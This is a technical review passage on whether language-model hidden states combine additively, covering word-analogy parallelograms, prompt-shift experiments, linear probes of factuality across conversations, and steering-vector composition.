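Looking only at a subspace can reveal parallelograms that other information hides. But if researchers choose the subspace's directions by how well the parallelograms fit, the parallelograms they find can be artifacts of that choice.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found that most candidate parallelograms in Gemma-2-2b were poor. They attributed this to distractor features such as word length. "Switzerland", for example, is much longer than "Austria", "Vienna" or "Bern". The parallelograms became far better when they used linear discriminant analysis to remove these features. This method finds directions in which the offsets differ between relations but agree within each one.

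Offsets that agree within a relation also make better parallelograms, so some improvement was certain. If there are ten relations with 50 pairs each, the 500 offsets vary in at most 490 directions after each relation's average offset is subtracted. Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,814 directions in which all the offsets of a relation agree exactly. Random vectors would give the same result. The distractors may well be real, but testing whether the chosen directions have captured a relation requires pairs left out of the analysis.

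Principal components carry less of this risk because they are computed from the variance of the vectors, without information about which words are paired. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) reduces hidden states from the middle layer to 20 principal components before measuring parallelograms. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on another model's reasoning had better parallelograms than its base model for every relation tested, and the improvement did not depend on the exact number of components.

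Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, started from principal components too, but then selected among them by fit. They gave six models prompts with five solved examples of a relation, such as a country and its capital. For each of 30 components in each layer, they predicted the answer token's coordinate from those of the query token and the separator between them:

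answer = α × query + β × separator + γ

The three best fits explained 65% to 99% of the variance on average, depending on the model and relation, compared with 1% to 2% after shuffling the answers. The shuffled fits went through the same selection, so picking the best of hundreds of fits can't explain the difference.

However, the shuffling also breaks links between an answer and its query that have nothing to do with the relation. The query, separator and answer are adjacent in the prompt. Song and Zhong found that neighbouring positions have similar vectors, so a component that tracks position would give all three tokens nearly the same coordinate and fit almost perfectly. Lee and Vijayan also replaced the answers with neutral tokens from the same prompt, and the fit disappeared. This is evidence against a property of the whole prompt as the explanation, but it is evidence against position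 only if the neutral tokens stood where the answers had been. Shuffling only among answers at the same place in different prompts would show whether position explains the fit.

The equation is also less strict than a parallelogram, which requires α = 1. With α = −1, applying the rule twice returns the original coordinate, so the equation could fit even the relation "opposite". This may partly explain why antonyms scored as high as 97%.

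Lee and Vijayan then doubled the last separator's coordinates along the three best components in five layers. In three of four models, this changed the answer in at least 96% of prompts, while equally large changes along the three worst components did so in 1% to 25%. In Gemma 3, doubling the best components changed the answer in about 70% of prompts for two relations and 9% for the third. The chosen directions therefore affect the output in most cases. But any change of answer counted, so the test doesn't show that the model computes answers by the fitted equation. To show this, the edit would have to produce a particular predicted word, as Merullo and colleagues' vector did with "Beijing".

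The concept lens is the least exposed to this problem. Feucht and colleagues selected its heads for copying names and set the number of heads using translation, so neither choice could directly favour correct analogies. They also chose a prefix for each task and compared results at the best layer, but the same choices were available for raw states and are unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points. This makes it more likely that the lens uncovered an existing arrangement of capitals and countries. Testing a lens built from 80 other heads in the same layers would show whether the arrangement is specific to concept heads.

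## Whether the effects of two prompt changes add

Word analogies compare different words in a fixed context. To test whether the effects of context add, researchers can keep the input fixed and change the prompt in two ways, first separately and then together. If the effects add, the input's embedding with both changes equals the sum of its embeddings with each change alone, minus its embedding with the original prompt.

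### Adding two shifts and reusing one

Let h(x, a, b) be the vector for input x, where a is 1 if the prompt includes the first change and 0 if not, and b does the same for the second change. The two shifts add for this input if

h(x, 1, 1) − h(x, 1, 0) − h(x, 0, 1) + h(x, 0, 0) = 0

This is the double difference again, but all four vectors belong to the same input, so the shifts may be quite different for another input. Reusing a shift on other inputs requires a separate property, that h(x, 1, 0) − h(x, 0, 0) is the same for every x. Two made-up cases show that either property can hold without the other.

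| Case | Input | Shift from first change | Shift from second change | Shift from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts add but vary | story 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Shifts add but vary | story 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, 3) | (−2, 3) |
| Same shifts, no addition | story 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Same shifts, no addition | story 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 3) |

If the first change causes the same shift whether or not the second is present, the two shifts must add.

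### Prompt shifts in log-probabilities

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Takase, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2026) tests whether the effects of two prompt changes add in 552 language models. It uses 10,000 pairs of prompts and responses from Tulu 3, a public collection for training chat models. Each model's vector contains the log-probabilities it assigns to the 10,000 responses, given their prompts. The responses are the same for all models, so randomness from generating text doesn't affect the comparison.

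They computed this vector four times for each model: with the original prompts (base), with "Let's think step by step" added (cot), with the prompt repeated (rep), and with the prompt repeated and the phrase added (both). The shifts are

- v_cot = ℓ_cot − ℓ_base
- v_rep = ℓ_rep − ℓ_base
- v_both = ℓ_both − ℓ_base

and the test is whether v_both = v_cot + v_rep. Each prompt has its own coordinate, so a change may help one response and hurt another. The test asks only for addition, not for a shift that suits all prompts.

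The plot of the results shows only the plane spanned by the average cot shift and the average rep shift, so it omits every deviation outside that plane. The four positions of many models form near-parallelograms in this plot, but the shifts may still fail to add in the full space. For example, if the separate shifts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the combined shift is (1, 1, 5), a plot of the first two coordinates shows perfect addition, although the error is over three times as long as the predicted shift. With 10,000 coordinates, an error in a random direction would typically keep only 1.4% of its length when projected onto the plane.

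The numerical error, which uses all the coordinates, had a median of 0.062 and a mean of 0.081. In smaller tests with 100 models and three sets of texts, the medians ranged from 0.061 to 0.083.

These low errors are hard to interpret because Takase and colleagues divide by the distance from the average base vector of all models to the model's vector under both changes, rather than by the length of the combined shift. That distance includes differences between models that no prompt caused. Suppose a model lies 10 units from the average and the two changes together move it 1 unit at right angles to that direction. Predicting no movement would give an error of 0.10, and an error of 0.062 would mean that the sum misses by 62% of the shift's length. If the changes instead moved the model 10 units, the same 0.062 would be only 9% of the shift.

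A comparison with simpler predictors of the combined shift would settle this, but the paper doesn't make one. These predictors could include no change, the larger of the two separate shifts, and the average combined shift of the other models.

The average log-probability per model gives some further support. The change under both modifications had a correlation of 0.987 with the sum of the separate changes. The two need not be equal to correlate this highly, since one could always be 70% of the other. The bootstrap interval, from 0.959 to 0.995, is also about eight times as wide as expected for 552 models with normally distributed changes, so a few models with very large changes probably influence the correlation strongly.

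### Predicting test scores for an untried prompt

Takase and colleagues then used the sum to predict models' scores on five question-answering tests under the combined prompt. They trained a ridge regression on 388 models to predict scores from centred log-probability vectors. For another 97 models, they replaced the vector for the combined prompt with the sum cot + rep − base. The predicted and true scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.91 on four tests and at 0.42 on the fifth, OpenBookQA.

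Most of this success could come from differences between models, because a strong model tends to score well with any of the four prompts. The regression might do almost as well with the base vector. Predicting the *change* in a model's score is harder. Even with the measured vector for the combined prompt, correlations between predicted and true changes were only 0.50 to 0.72.

The score changes themselves also looked additive. Across 485 models, the sum of the two separate changes correlated with the combined change at 0.84 to 0.92, depending on the test. These values are clearly above chance, although the chance level is much higher than zero here because both sides subtract the same base score. If all four scores were unrelated noise of equal variance, the correlation would be 2/√12, or 0.58.

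### Why log-probabilities are not hidden states

The effects of two prompt changes on log-probabilities can fail to add even when their effects on hidden states add exactly. For example, suppose a model chooses between two next tokens that start with equal scores. Each prompt change adds 2 to the first token's score, and both together add 4. The token's log-probability rises by 0.57 with either change alone and by 0.67 with both, about 40% less than the sum of the separate rises, 1.13. A rise of 1.13 is impossible because the token's probability would exceed one.

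If each change adds only 0.1 to the score, the shortfall is under 3%. The effects of small changes to a smooth function nearly always add, and Takase and colleagues note that approximate linearity would explain their result. Judging how demanding a test the models passed requires knowing the size of the shifts relative to the error.

Log odds between two answers have no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed one. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found that assigning one number to each prompt fragment and adding those numbers explained a median of about 75% of the variation in such log odds on new prompts, across 16 models.

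Neither result is direct evidence about hidden states. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, each with its own hidden state, and many different hidden states can produce the same total.

### Two cues in one conversation

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested whether the effects of two cues add in the hidden states themselves. Its conversations contain indirect hints about a user's race, gender or age, such as a cultural reference, and end with a request for five films. A combined conversation has two hints of one kind and two of another. In the matching single-cue conversations, neutral text replaces one kind of hint, and in the neutral conversation it replaces both.

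The researchers took the last token's hidden state in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, at layers that affect the recommendations. They subtracted the neutral state to get the shifts v_A, v_B and v_AB, then fitted

v_AB ≈ α v_A + β v_B

separately for every conversation and layer. Exact addition requires α = β = 1. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, and the averages were below one for the other models and pairs too.

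They measure fit as one minus the ratio of the error's length to the length of v_AB. The table also gives the average fits as approximate shares of squared length, which are easier to compare with explained variance. The last row is a calculation for four unrelated hidden states of equal length.

| Shifts used to fit the combined shift | Fit | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Both, from the same conversation | 0.646 | 87% |
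| The better one, from the same conversation | 0.443 | 69% |
| Both, from another conversation | 0.095 | 18% |
| Both, if all hidden states are unrelated | 0.18 | 33% |

The last row is above zero because the three shifts share a neutral state. Shifts from another conversation don't share that state, so 0.095 is too low a baseline. Even compared with 0.18, a fit of 0.646 is good evidence that both cues contribute to the combined shift in roughly the way they do alone. However, the free weights make this test more lenient than a double difference, and an error of 35% of the shift's length is far from exact addition.

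Yan and colleagues conclude from the third row that the linear structure is specific to each conversation, meaning that the shifts add within a conversation but do not carry over to others. But the researchers drew the hints at random from a pool, so another conversation usually has different hints as well as a different topic. The low fit therefore doesn't show that the *same* hint has a different effect in another conversation. Testing that would require inserting identical hints into many conversations.

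The effects on the recommendations seemed to add less well than the effects on the hidden states. Yan and colleagues measured the distance between the plot summaries of the recommended films and those from the neutral conversation as one minus the cosine between text embeddings. With both cues, this distance was 28% to 38% less than the sum of the distances for each cue alone.

That comparison is biased towards a shortfall. Almost any change to a conversation may alter a few titles, and adding two distances counts this effect twice. If every change produced an equally different list, the combined distance would be 50% below the sum even if the cues themselves had no particular effect. A double difference is fairer, and the researchers computed one for the share of films that fit a stereotype. For the first kind of cue in each pair, it averaged −0.0007 over 90 comparisons, and none differed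 significantly from zero. So the output may be closer to additive than the distances suggest, although many of these cues had little effect on the films even on their own.

### One map for all inputs

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, study whether the same shift can be reused across inputs. They keep a set of texts or images fixed and change the question about them. For example, with 1,920 short stories, they ask for the topic in prompt A and the emotion in prompt B. They record the last token's hidden state under each prompt and look for a single map that turns every A state into the matching B state.

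They fit five maps of increasing flexibility at each layer. In the table, x is an A state, a is the average A state and b is the average B state.

| Tier | Map | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x − a + b | Add one shift to every state |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | c(x − a)Q + b | Also turn, mirror or resize the whole set |
| Rotation and axis scaling | (x − a)QD + b | Also stretch each axis by its own factor |
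| Affine | (x − a)M + b | Mix the coordinates in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | g(x − a) + b | Bend the set, using a small neural network |

Only translation fits the additive model, because it shifts every input by the same vector. The other maps also apply one rule to all inputs, but the shift depends on the input. For example, a quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The shifts are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are at right angles, so the direction of the second can't be predicted from the first alone.

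The score for a map f is the share of the change between prompts that it predicts for inputs left out of the fitting:

R² = 1 − Σ |x_B − f(x_A)|² / Σ |x_B − x_A|²

For translation, this score is a held-out version of the stricter score for variation within words. Stories replace the words, and the two questions are the contexts. With a thousand or more inputs, its chance level is practically zero.

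### How much a shift explains

Translation accounted for the largest share of the explained change overall, followed by the extra contributions of the affine map and of rotation with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and the nonlinear network added little. This order held on average for every type of prompt pair. Cheng and Kriegeskorte plot these shares but don't give an overall percentage for translation.

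Translation dominated most in the early layers, where the hidden states changed little between prompts. The squared change there was about 0.01% to 1% of the squared length of the hidden states, compared with 10% to 100% near the top. Translation probably dominated early because the last token has hardly combined the question with the text in those layers, so the two have had little opportunity to interact. The more flexible maps contributed mostly in the middle and later layers, and most in the last ones.

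Translation accounted for less of the change in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, while rotation, scaling and nonlinear changes accounted for more. Among the vision-language models, translation accounted for more of the change in the late layers of BLIP-2 than in those of LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL. A rogue dimension that changes with the wording of the question could make translation seem to fit the other coordinates better than it does.

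Pairs of yes-or-no questions needed more rotation and affine mixing on average. This is expected because changing the question from "Does this text express joy?" to "Does this text express sadness?" changes the answer from yes to no for a joyful story and from no to yes for a sad one. These changes need opposite shifts, so no single vector can produce both. In Llama-3 and Qwen3, rotation mattered more for such pairs than for others, which is consistent with this explanation. OPT-2.7B, which has had no instruction training, showed the opposite pattern.

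Translation also can't group the stories by emotion, because adding the same vector to every state leaves the distances between them unchanged. Rotation with uniform scaling leaves the proportions of those distances unchanged. Yet in the upper layers, the question about emotion brought stories with the same emotion closer together. The shared shift can't explain any of this part of the prompt's effect, however large the shift's R² is. The affine map was the first to come close to reproducing the new arrangement. The nonlinear network did best, but its lead over the affine map was smaller than the affine map's lead over axis scaling.

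Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine map is a good approximation to the effect of a prompt. However, the nonlinear network they compare it with is weak. It has only 512 hidden units for states with thousands of coordinates, so it can't represent every affine map. They acknowledge that a more powerful network might have explained more.

### Putting the mapped states back

To test whether the maps capture what matters for the answer, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran each model on prompt A, replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with the mapped state, and let the model continue. For comparison, they also inserted the real state from prompt B. Both runs left the rest of prompt A unchanged, so later layers could still use information from question A.

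Translation alone often made the model answer question B, and each more flexible map brought its answers closer to those it gave with the real B state. In one test of LLaVA-OneVision on photographs, prompt A was "What is 2+2?" and prompt B asked how many people were in the image. After translation, the model said "two" for six of seven images. With rotation and uniform scaling, it gave zero for the two images without people and "five" for an image with five. The translation, which was the same for every image, made the model answer with a count, but the number depended on how the information specific to each image moved.

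When the question changed from whether there are people to how many there are, translation alone was enough for four of seven images in LLaVA-OneVision, while the affine map matched the real B state on all seven. For the same change in Qwen3-VL, translation left the answer at "yes, there are people" for all five images shown. Rotation with uniform scaling produced the right kind of answer for two of them, axis scaling for three, and the affine map for all five. These are selected examples, but they agree with the average scores.

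The maps transferred better to new wordings than to new kinds of text. In Llama-3, a map fitted with a reworded question about emotion worked almost as well for the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, this was true mainly in the deeper layers. When the researchers fitted Llama-3's maps on the emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less of the change in the deeper layers. Maps fitted on the passages transferred better to the stories.

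Maps of this kind also suggest when two prompt changes should add. Suppose the first change moves a state by v, and the second then turns any state y into Ny + c. Applying one after the other gives a total shift that differs from the sum of the separate shifts by

(N − I) v

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. If the second change is a pure translation, N equals I and the shifts add exactly, even if the first shift varies from input to input. If the second change rotates or mixes coordinates, the error grows with the size of the first shift. Cheng and Kriegeskorte changed one question at a time, so whether real prompt changes combine in this way remains untested.

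## Concept directions that change with the conversation

A long conversation changes the prompt far more than a single extra question does, but under the additive model it could still hardly affect how a language model separates true statements from false ones. Researchers can check this with a probe, a linear classifier trained on hidden states.

### What an additive context could change

A probe gives each hidden state h the score w·h + b, where w is a direction and b a constant, and labels the state "true" if the score is positive. Suppose a conversation adds the same vector c to every state. Every score then changes by w·c. If w·c is −5, a true answer that scored 2 now scores −3, and a false answer that scored −2 now scores −7. The probe labels both answers false, but moving the threshold from 0 to −5 restores the correct labels. The direction that best separates true from false states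 is unchanged, because all the states moved by the same vector.

The gap between the two scores is the margin, which is 4 in both cases. Between an empty prompt and a conversation, the margin changes by

w · [h(true, conversation) − h(false, conversation) − h(true, empty) + h(false, empty)]

This is the double difference, measured along w. Any real change in the margin therefore means that additivity fails, and a negative margin requires an interaction along w larger than the original gap. A constant margin would be weaker evidence for additivity, since the interaction could be orthogonal to w.

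### Factuality scores after a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this margin, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half of which had "Yes" as the correct answer. They gave the model each question with both answers and recorded the hidden state at the "Yes" or "No" token. That token comes after the conversation, so its hidden state can show an interaction. To find the first direction, they fitted a logistic regression to 90% of a set of general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and kept the rest for testing. They found a second direction in the same way, using questions about ethics.

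Lampinen and colleagues' first probes, fitted without any earlier text, failed on "opposite day", a short exchange in which the user tells the model to give the opposite of the real answer. Two examples follow the instruction. By the end of the exchange, the margins for factuality and ethics were both negative. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal. These probes may have tracked the answer the model was likely to give, which is normally the true one. For the remaining factuality tests, the researchers therefore trained the probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that its direction had to work in both cases.

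They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. In one, an AI discusses its own consciousness. In the other, an AI explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The model's answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often those answers were correct.

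| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The specialised question sets seem to be small, since 86.4% and 36.4% would be 19 and 8 correct answers out of 22. The right answers to the questions about consciousness are also debatable, and Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

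Some of the change was additive. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of both true and false answers drifted towards "false", as they would if the context added the same vector to each. The reversal occurred in addition to this drift, and changing the threshold could not correct it.

The probe could separate true from false reliably only from about layers 24 to 26 onwards, and the reversal was present throughout those layers. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer for their main results partly by how well the probe handled general questions after these same conversations, which favours stable scores for those questions. But the different sets of questions kept the same order in every layer, so the choice of layer can't explain the contrast between them. Model size did make a difference. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and there was little change in the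 4-billion-parameter one.

### Rotation, role play or a mislabelled probe

A conversation might rotate the directions that separate true and false answers, as some of the maps between prompts do. The rotation would have to differ by subject, because a uniform one would also have changed the margin on the general questions. Fitting a new probe to the consciousness questions *after* the conversation would show whether the model still separates their true and false answers along another direction.

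Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model is role-playing and its states adapt to whatever part it is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. When the researchers followed the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers, the margin moved much of the way back. Science-fiction stories that the model told at the user's request had far less effect than the conversations. It made little difference whether Gemma wrote its side of the consciousness conversation or the researchers replayed someone else's.

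The probe could also have tracked what the current speaker sincerely claims, rather than what is true. The opposite-day training excludes a probe that follows the answer an instruction calls for, but not this one, because the speaker on opposite day knows the real answers and inverts them. The speaker in the chakra conversation makes its claims in earnest. A probe for sincere claims would produce the observed results, with its output unchanged on general facts, reversed on chakras and switching sides during the argument. This explanation is hard to distinguish from role play, and if it is correct, "factuality" is the wrong name for the direction.

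For the additive model, though, it doesn't matter what w represents, because the margin is a double difference along w. A general drift towards answering "Yes" can't explain the result either, because it cancels in a balanced set of questions.

Some probes classify general questions less stably than others. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent answers. Even when it classified general questions well in an empty prompt, it often did worse than chance on them after a conversation.

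### From a probe to a steering vector

A probe only reads a direction, while a steering vector pushes hidden states along one. The usual recipe starts with prompts that each have two possible answers, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example of choosing between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week, where taking the 10 dollars shows a preference for quick rewards. Subtracting one answer's hidden state from the other's gives a difference for every prompt, and the steering vector is the average:

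s = average of [h(prompt, answer with the behaviour) − h(prompt, answer without it)]

While the model generates text, the software adds λs to the hidden state at a chosen layer, where λ sets the strength.

If the effects of prompt and behaviour added exactly, every difference would equal s, so any scatter around s is an interaction between the two. When the differences have equal lengths, the square of their average cosine with s gives the fraction of their squared length that s accounts for. An average cosine of 0.5 means that the prompts share only 25% of the change, measured by squared length. For 250 unrelated differences, the average cosine would be about 0.06.

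Steering also relies on later layers to respond to s in the same way in every prompt, which additivity at one layer can't guarantee.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Braun tested steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each vector was computed at layer 13 from 250 prompts and tested on 500 others. On average, steering raised the intended answer's score relative to the alternative's, but it lowered that relative score for about a third of test prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

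Steering worked better on datasets where the individual differences agreed more closely with s, and where the states for the two answers overlapped less along s. The link with agreement is partly arithmetic. Averaging differences that disagree gives a shorter vector, and Braun did not rescale the vectors, so datasets with poor agreement got a weaker push. The share of prompts that moved the wrong way is a fairer measure because it depends less on the size of the push, and it also fell as agreement rose.

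The differences can agree poorly even when the effects of prompt, behaviour and answer word add exactly. In a balanced dataset, the answer that shows the behaviour is "Yes" for half of the prompts and "No" for the other half. Each difference therefore includes the change between "Yes" and "No", with a sign that depends on the prompt. If this part is as long as the behaviour part and at right angles to it, the average cosine with the mean difference is only 0.71.

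Braun also made vectors without filling in an answer, by placing before each question an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. This is closer to a context shift, and the shifts agreed with each other far better than those made with filled-in answers. In most datasets, the average of ten shifts had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full dataset, which requires the shared vector to account for roughly half or more of the squared length of the individual shifts. Yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the others. An instruction may move different questions in much the same way, but some of that shared movement probably reflects the instruction's wording rather than the behaviour.

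Vectors derived from different kinds of prompt for the same behaviour had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86 with one another, but performed about equally well on average. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for many behaviours. The low similarities also make it unlikely that every successful vector matched a single direction that the model uses to represent the behaviour.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the search for predictors to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how fast the intended answer's score rises relative to the alternative's as λ increases. The table gives the range of correlations between steerability and four measures across the six models.

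| Measure | What it captures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Squared length of s, relative to the variance within the two groups of states | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment | Average cosine between the differences and s | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to separate the groups | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Number of dimensions in which the differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 |

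The signal-to-noise ratio still had a correlation of 0.74 with steerability after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. But it is a poor measure of additivity because it counts all variation between prompts as noise. If the behaviour shifted very different prompts by exactly the same vector, the ratio could be low even though the mean alignment would be 1. Mean alignment is the relevant measure of additivity, and it predicted steerability nearly as well.

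To explain the correlations, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial states by adding one true behaviour direction to several random ones. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely s matched the true direction, and only −0.33 with the number of random directions in use. So if a behaviour has a true direction, a high ratio suggests that averaging has found it. Because the artificial states were built as sums, they can't show that real states are also sums.

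### Adding two steering vectors

If the effects of two steering vectors add, every trait's score under both vectors should equal its baseline plus the changes that each vector causes alone. *PERSONA* (2026) includes a small test of this. The baseline score for carelessness was 2.8. A vector for inventiveness raised it by 0.7 and a vector for nervousness raised it by 7.7, which predicts a combined score of 11.2, exactly the score measured. The two intended traits scored 87.9 and 44.8 under both vectors, close to their scores of 88.4 and 45.6 when steered separately. The carelessness match is impressive, but it covers only one side effect of one pair of vectors.

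Larger experiments are less encouraging. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) combined vectors for writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With two vectors at once, each trait scored on average 16 to 40 points lower, out of 100, than with its own vector alone. One method averages the two vectors, which halves the strength of each and would lower scores even if the effects added perfectly. But the methods that kept both vectors at about full strength also lost 16 to 29 points, and their average coherence was only 37 to 56 out of 100.

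The tuning may explain much of this. Subbiah and colleagues had made each vector as effective as possible while keeping its average coherence at 75 or above. Adding two equally long vectors at right angles moves the state 41% further than either does alone, which could easily take it beyond the range where the model still writes sensibly. The problem would then be how large a shift the later layers can handle, and it could occur even if the model's own context shifts added exactly.

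Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success by adding each vector at the layer where it worked best. In four Llama and Qwen models, a vector for the output language combined well with one that reduces refusals, and the pair did better than written instructions. Combining the language vector with one for brevity was less reliable and generally did worse than instructions. They suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles, since the language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly in later layers. With so few pairs, the effect of the angle is hard to separate from other differences between the traits. Their score combines success on each trait with the relevance of the answer, so it measures whether the vectors work together but doesn't test whether their effects sum.

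Vectors can interfere with each other even when their effects simply add. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic one. If the vectors have length one, the sum of the concise and expert vectors pushes 0.55 units along each of the two directions, while the sum of the casual and empathetic vectors pushes 1.46. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) labels a pair of persona vectors "destructive" if each trait loses more than 20 points when both vectors are active. A pair with perfectly additive effects could meet this definition if each vector lowers the other's trait when used alone.

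Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, compared the vectors themselves. Three models played fictional characters with scores for eight personality traits. The researchers calculated a vector for each trait by subtracting the average state for the ten lowest-scoring characters from the average state for the ten highest-scoring. They extracted a joint vector for a pair of traits the same way, ranking the characters by the sum of both scores, and fitted it as a weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors. Over twelve pairs, the matching single-trait vectors fitted better than unrelated ones but left substantial residuals. Some residual is inevitable because each vector depends on its own set of 20 characters. Extracting the same joint vector twice from different characters would measure how much of the residual is sampling noise.

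### What steering can reveal about context

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state by construction. If the output changes as intended, later layers respond to that vector, but the context in a prompt may work quite differently. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared the two in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They gave Qwen examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama examples of translating English into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples so the task was no longer clear. They then tried to restore the task by changing the last token's state at one layer.

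The table shows each intervention's effect on the score of the right answer, as a percentage of the gain from inserting the correct prompt's states at that layer and all later ones.

| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural shift | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Exact state from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |

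At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural shift in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other structured vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the one for the task. So steering succeeded without reproducing what the examples do to the state at that layer. The researchers selected these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common such a mismatch is.

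Editing a model's hidden state can change a value that the model uses in its next step. Shih and colleagues also trained a model to write down a changing state after each of a series of moves. When they edited the hidden state to represent a different value, the model applied the next move to that value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. With random edits of the same kind, it did so in about 2% of cases.

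Steering can also work with a vector that is not additive. In the month-interval task, Arora and colleagues changed the model's answers by steering with the interaction terms of the hidden state. Terms for two months worked in the middle layers, and terms for all three months worked in later layers.

The last row of the table shows why failed steering doesn't refute additivity. If the examples added exactly the same vector to every prompt, adding that vector would produce the state from the correct prompt. Inserting that state had almost no effect, so steering would have failed even if the examples' effect were perfectly additive. The inserted state probably had so little effect because later layers keep drawing information from earlier tokens, which still included the shuffled examples.

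A change of context can even reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction at the token before the answer and used it to push Gemma towards "Yes". This worked in an empty prompt and after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it made "No" more likely. The added vector was the same each time, so the reversal must come from how later layers responded to it. The result therefore leaves open whether the conversation's own effect on the edited layer was additive.

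Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a much simpler relation between steering and context in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, steered it towards or away from that persona, and modelled the log odds of an answer in character as

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

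where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and α are fitted constants. Over five personas, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The relation held only for moderate strengths, and in some other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

This sum describes the model's output, so it isn't direct evidence about hidden states. In the formula, a fixed amount of steering changes the log odds equally in every context, so the formula can't produce the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues saw after the chakra conversation. The two experiments used different models and steering directions, and the examples in Bigelow's prompts all supported the persona that the vector represented. Adding an m × N term and fitting the formula to conversations that change direction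 would test how far the simple sum holds.

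## Whether additivity shows separate internal features

A good additive fit to a set of hidden states does not by itself show that the language model stores each factor as a separate feature, which researchers could read and change without affecting the others. A theorem links additivity to disentanglement, but in a weaker sense than this.

### What an exact sum guarantees

Trager and colleagues use Higgins and colleagues' (2018) definition of disentanglement, which is based on swaps. In captions that combine three colours with two objects, we can swap "red" and "green" throughout and leave the objects alone, or swap "bike" and "house" and leave the colours alone. The embeddings are linearly disentangled if their space splits into one subspace per factor, and every swap corresponds to an invertible linear map that acts only within its own factor's subspace. Trager and colleagues prove that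 such maps exist if the embeddings are decomposable and span as many dimensions as their grid allows, which is four for a three-by-two grid. Conversely, if such maps exist, the embeddings are decomposable.

The ideal words for the colours span one subspace, and those for the objects span another. The maps exist because, at the maximum dimension, these subspaces and the mean are linearly independent, so a linear map can swap two colour vectors and leave the other ideal words and the mean unchanged.

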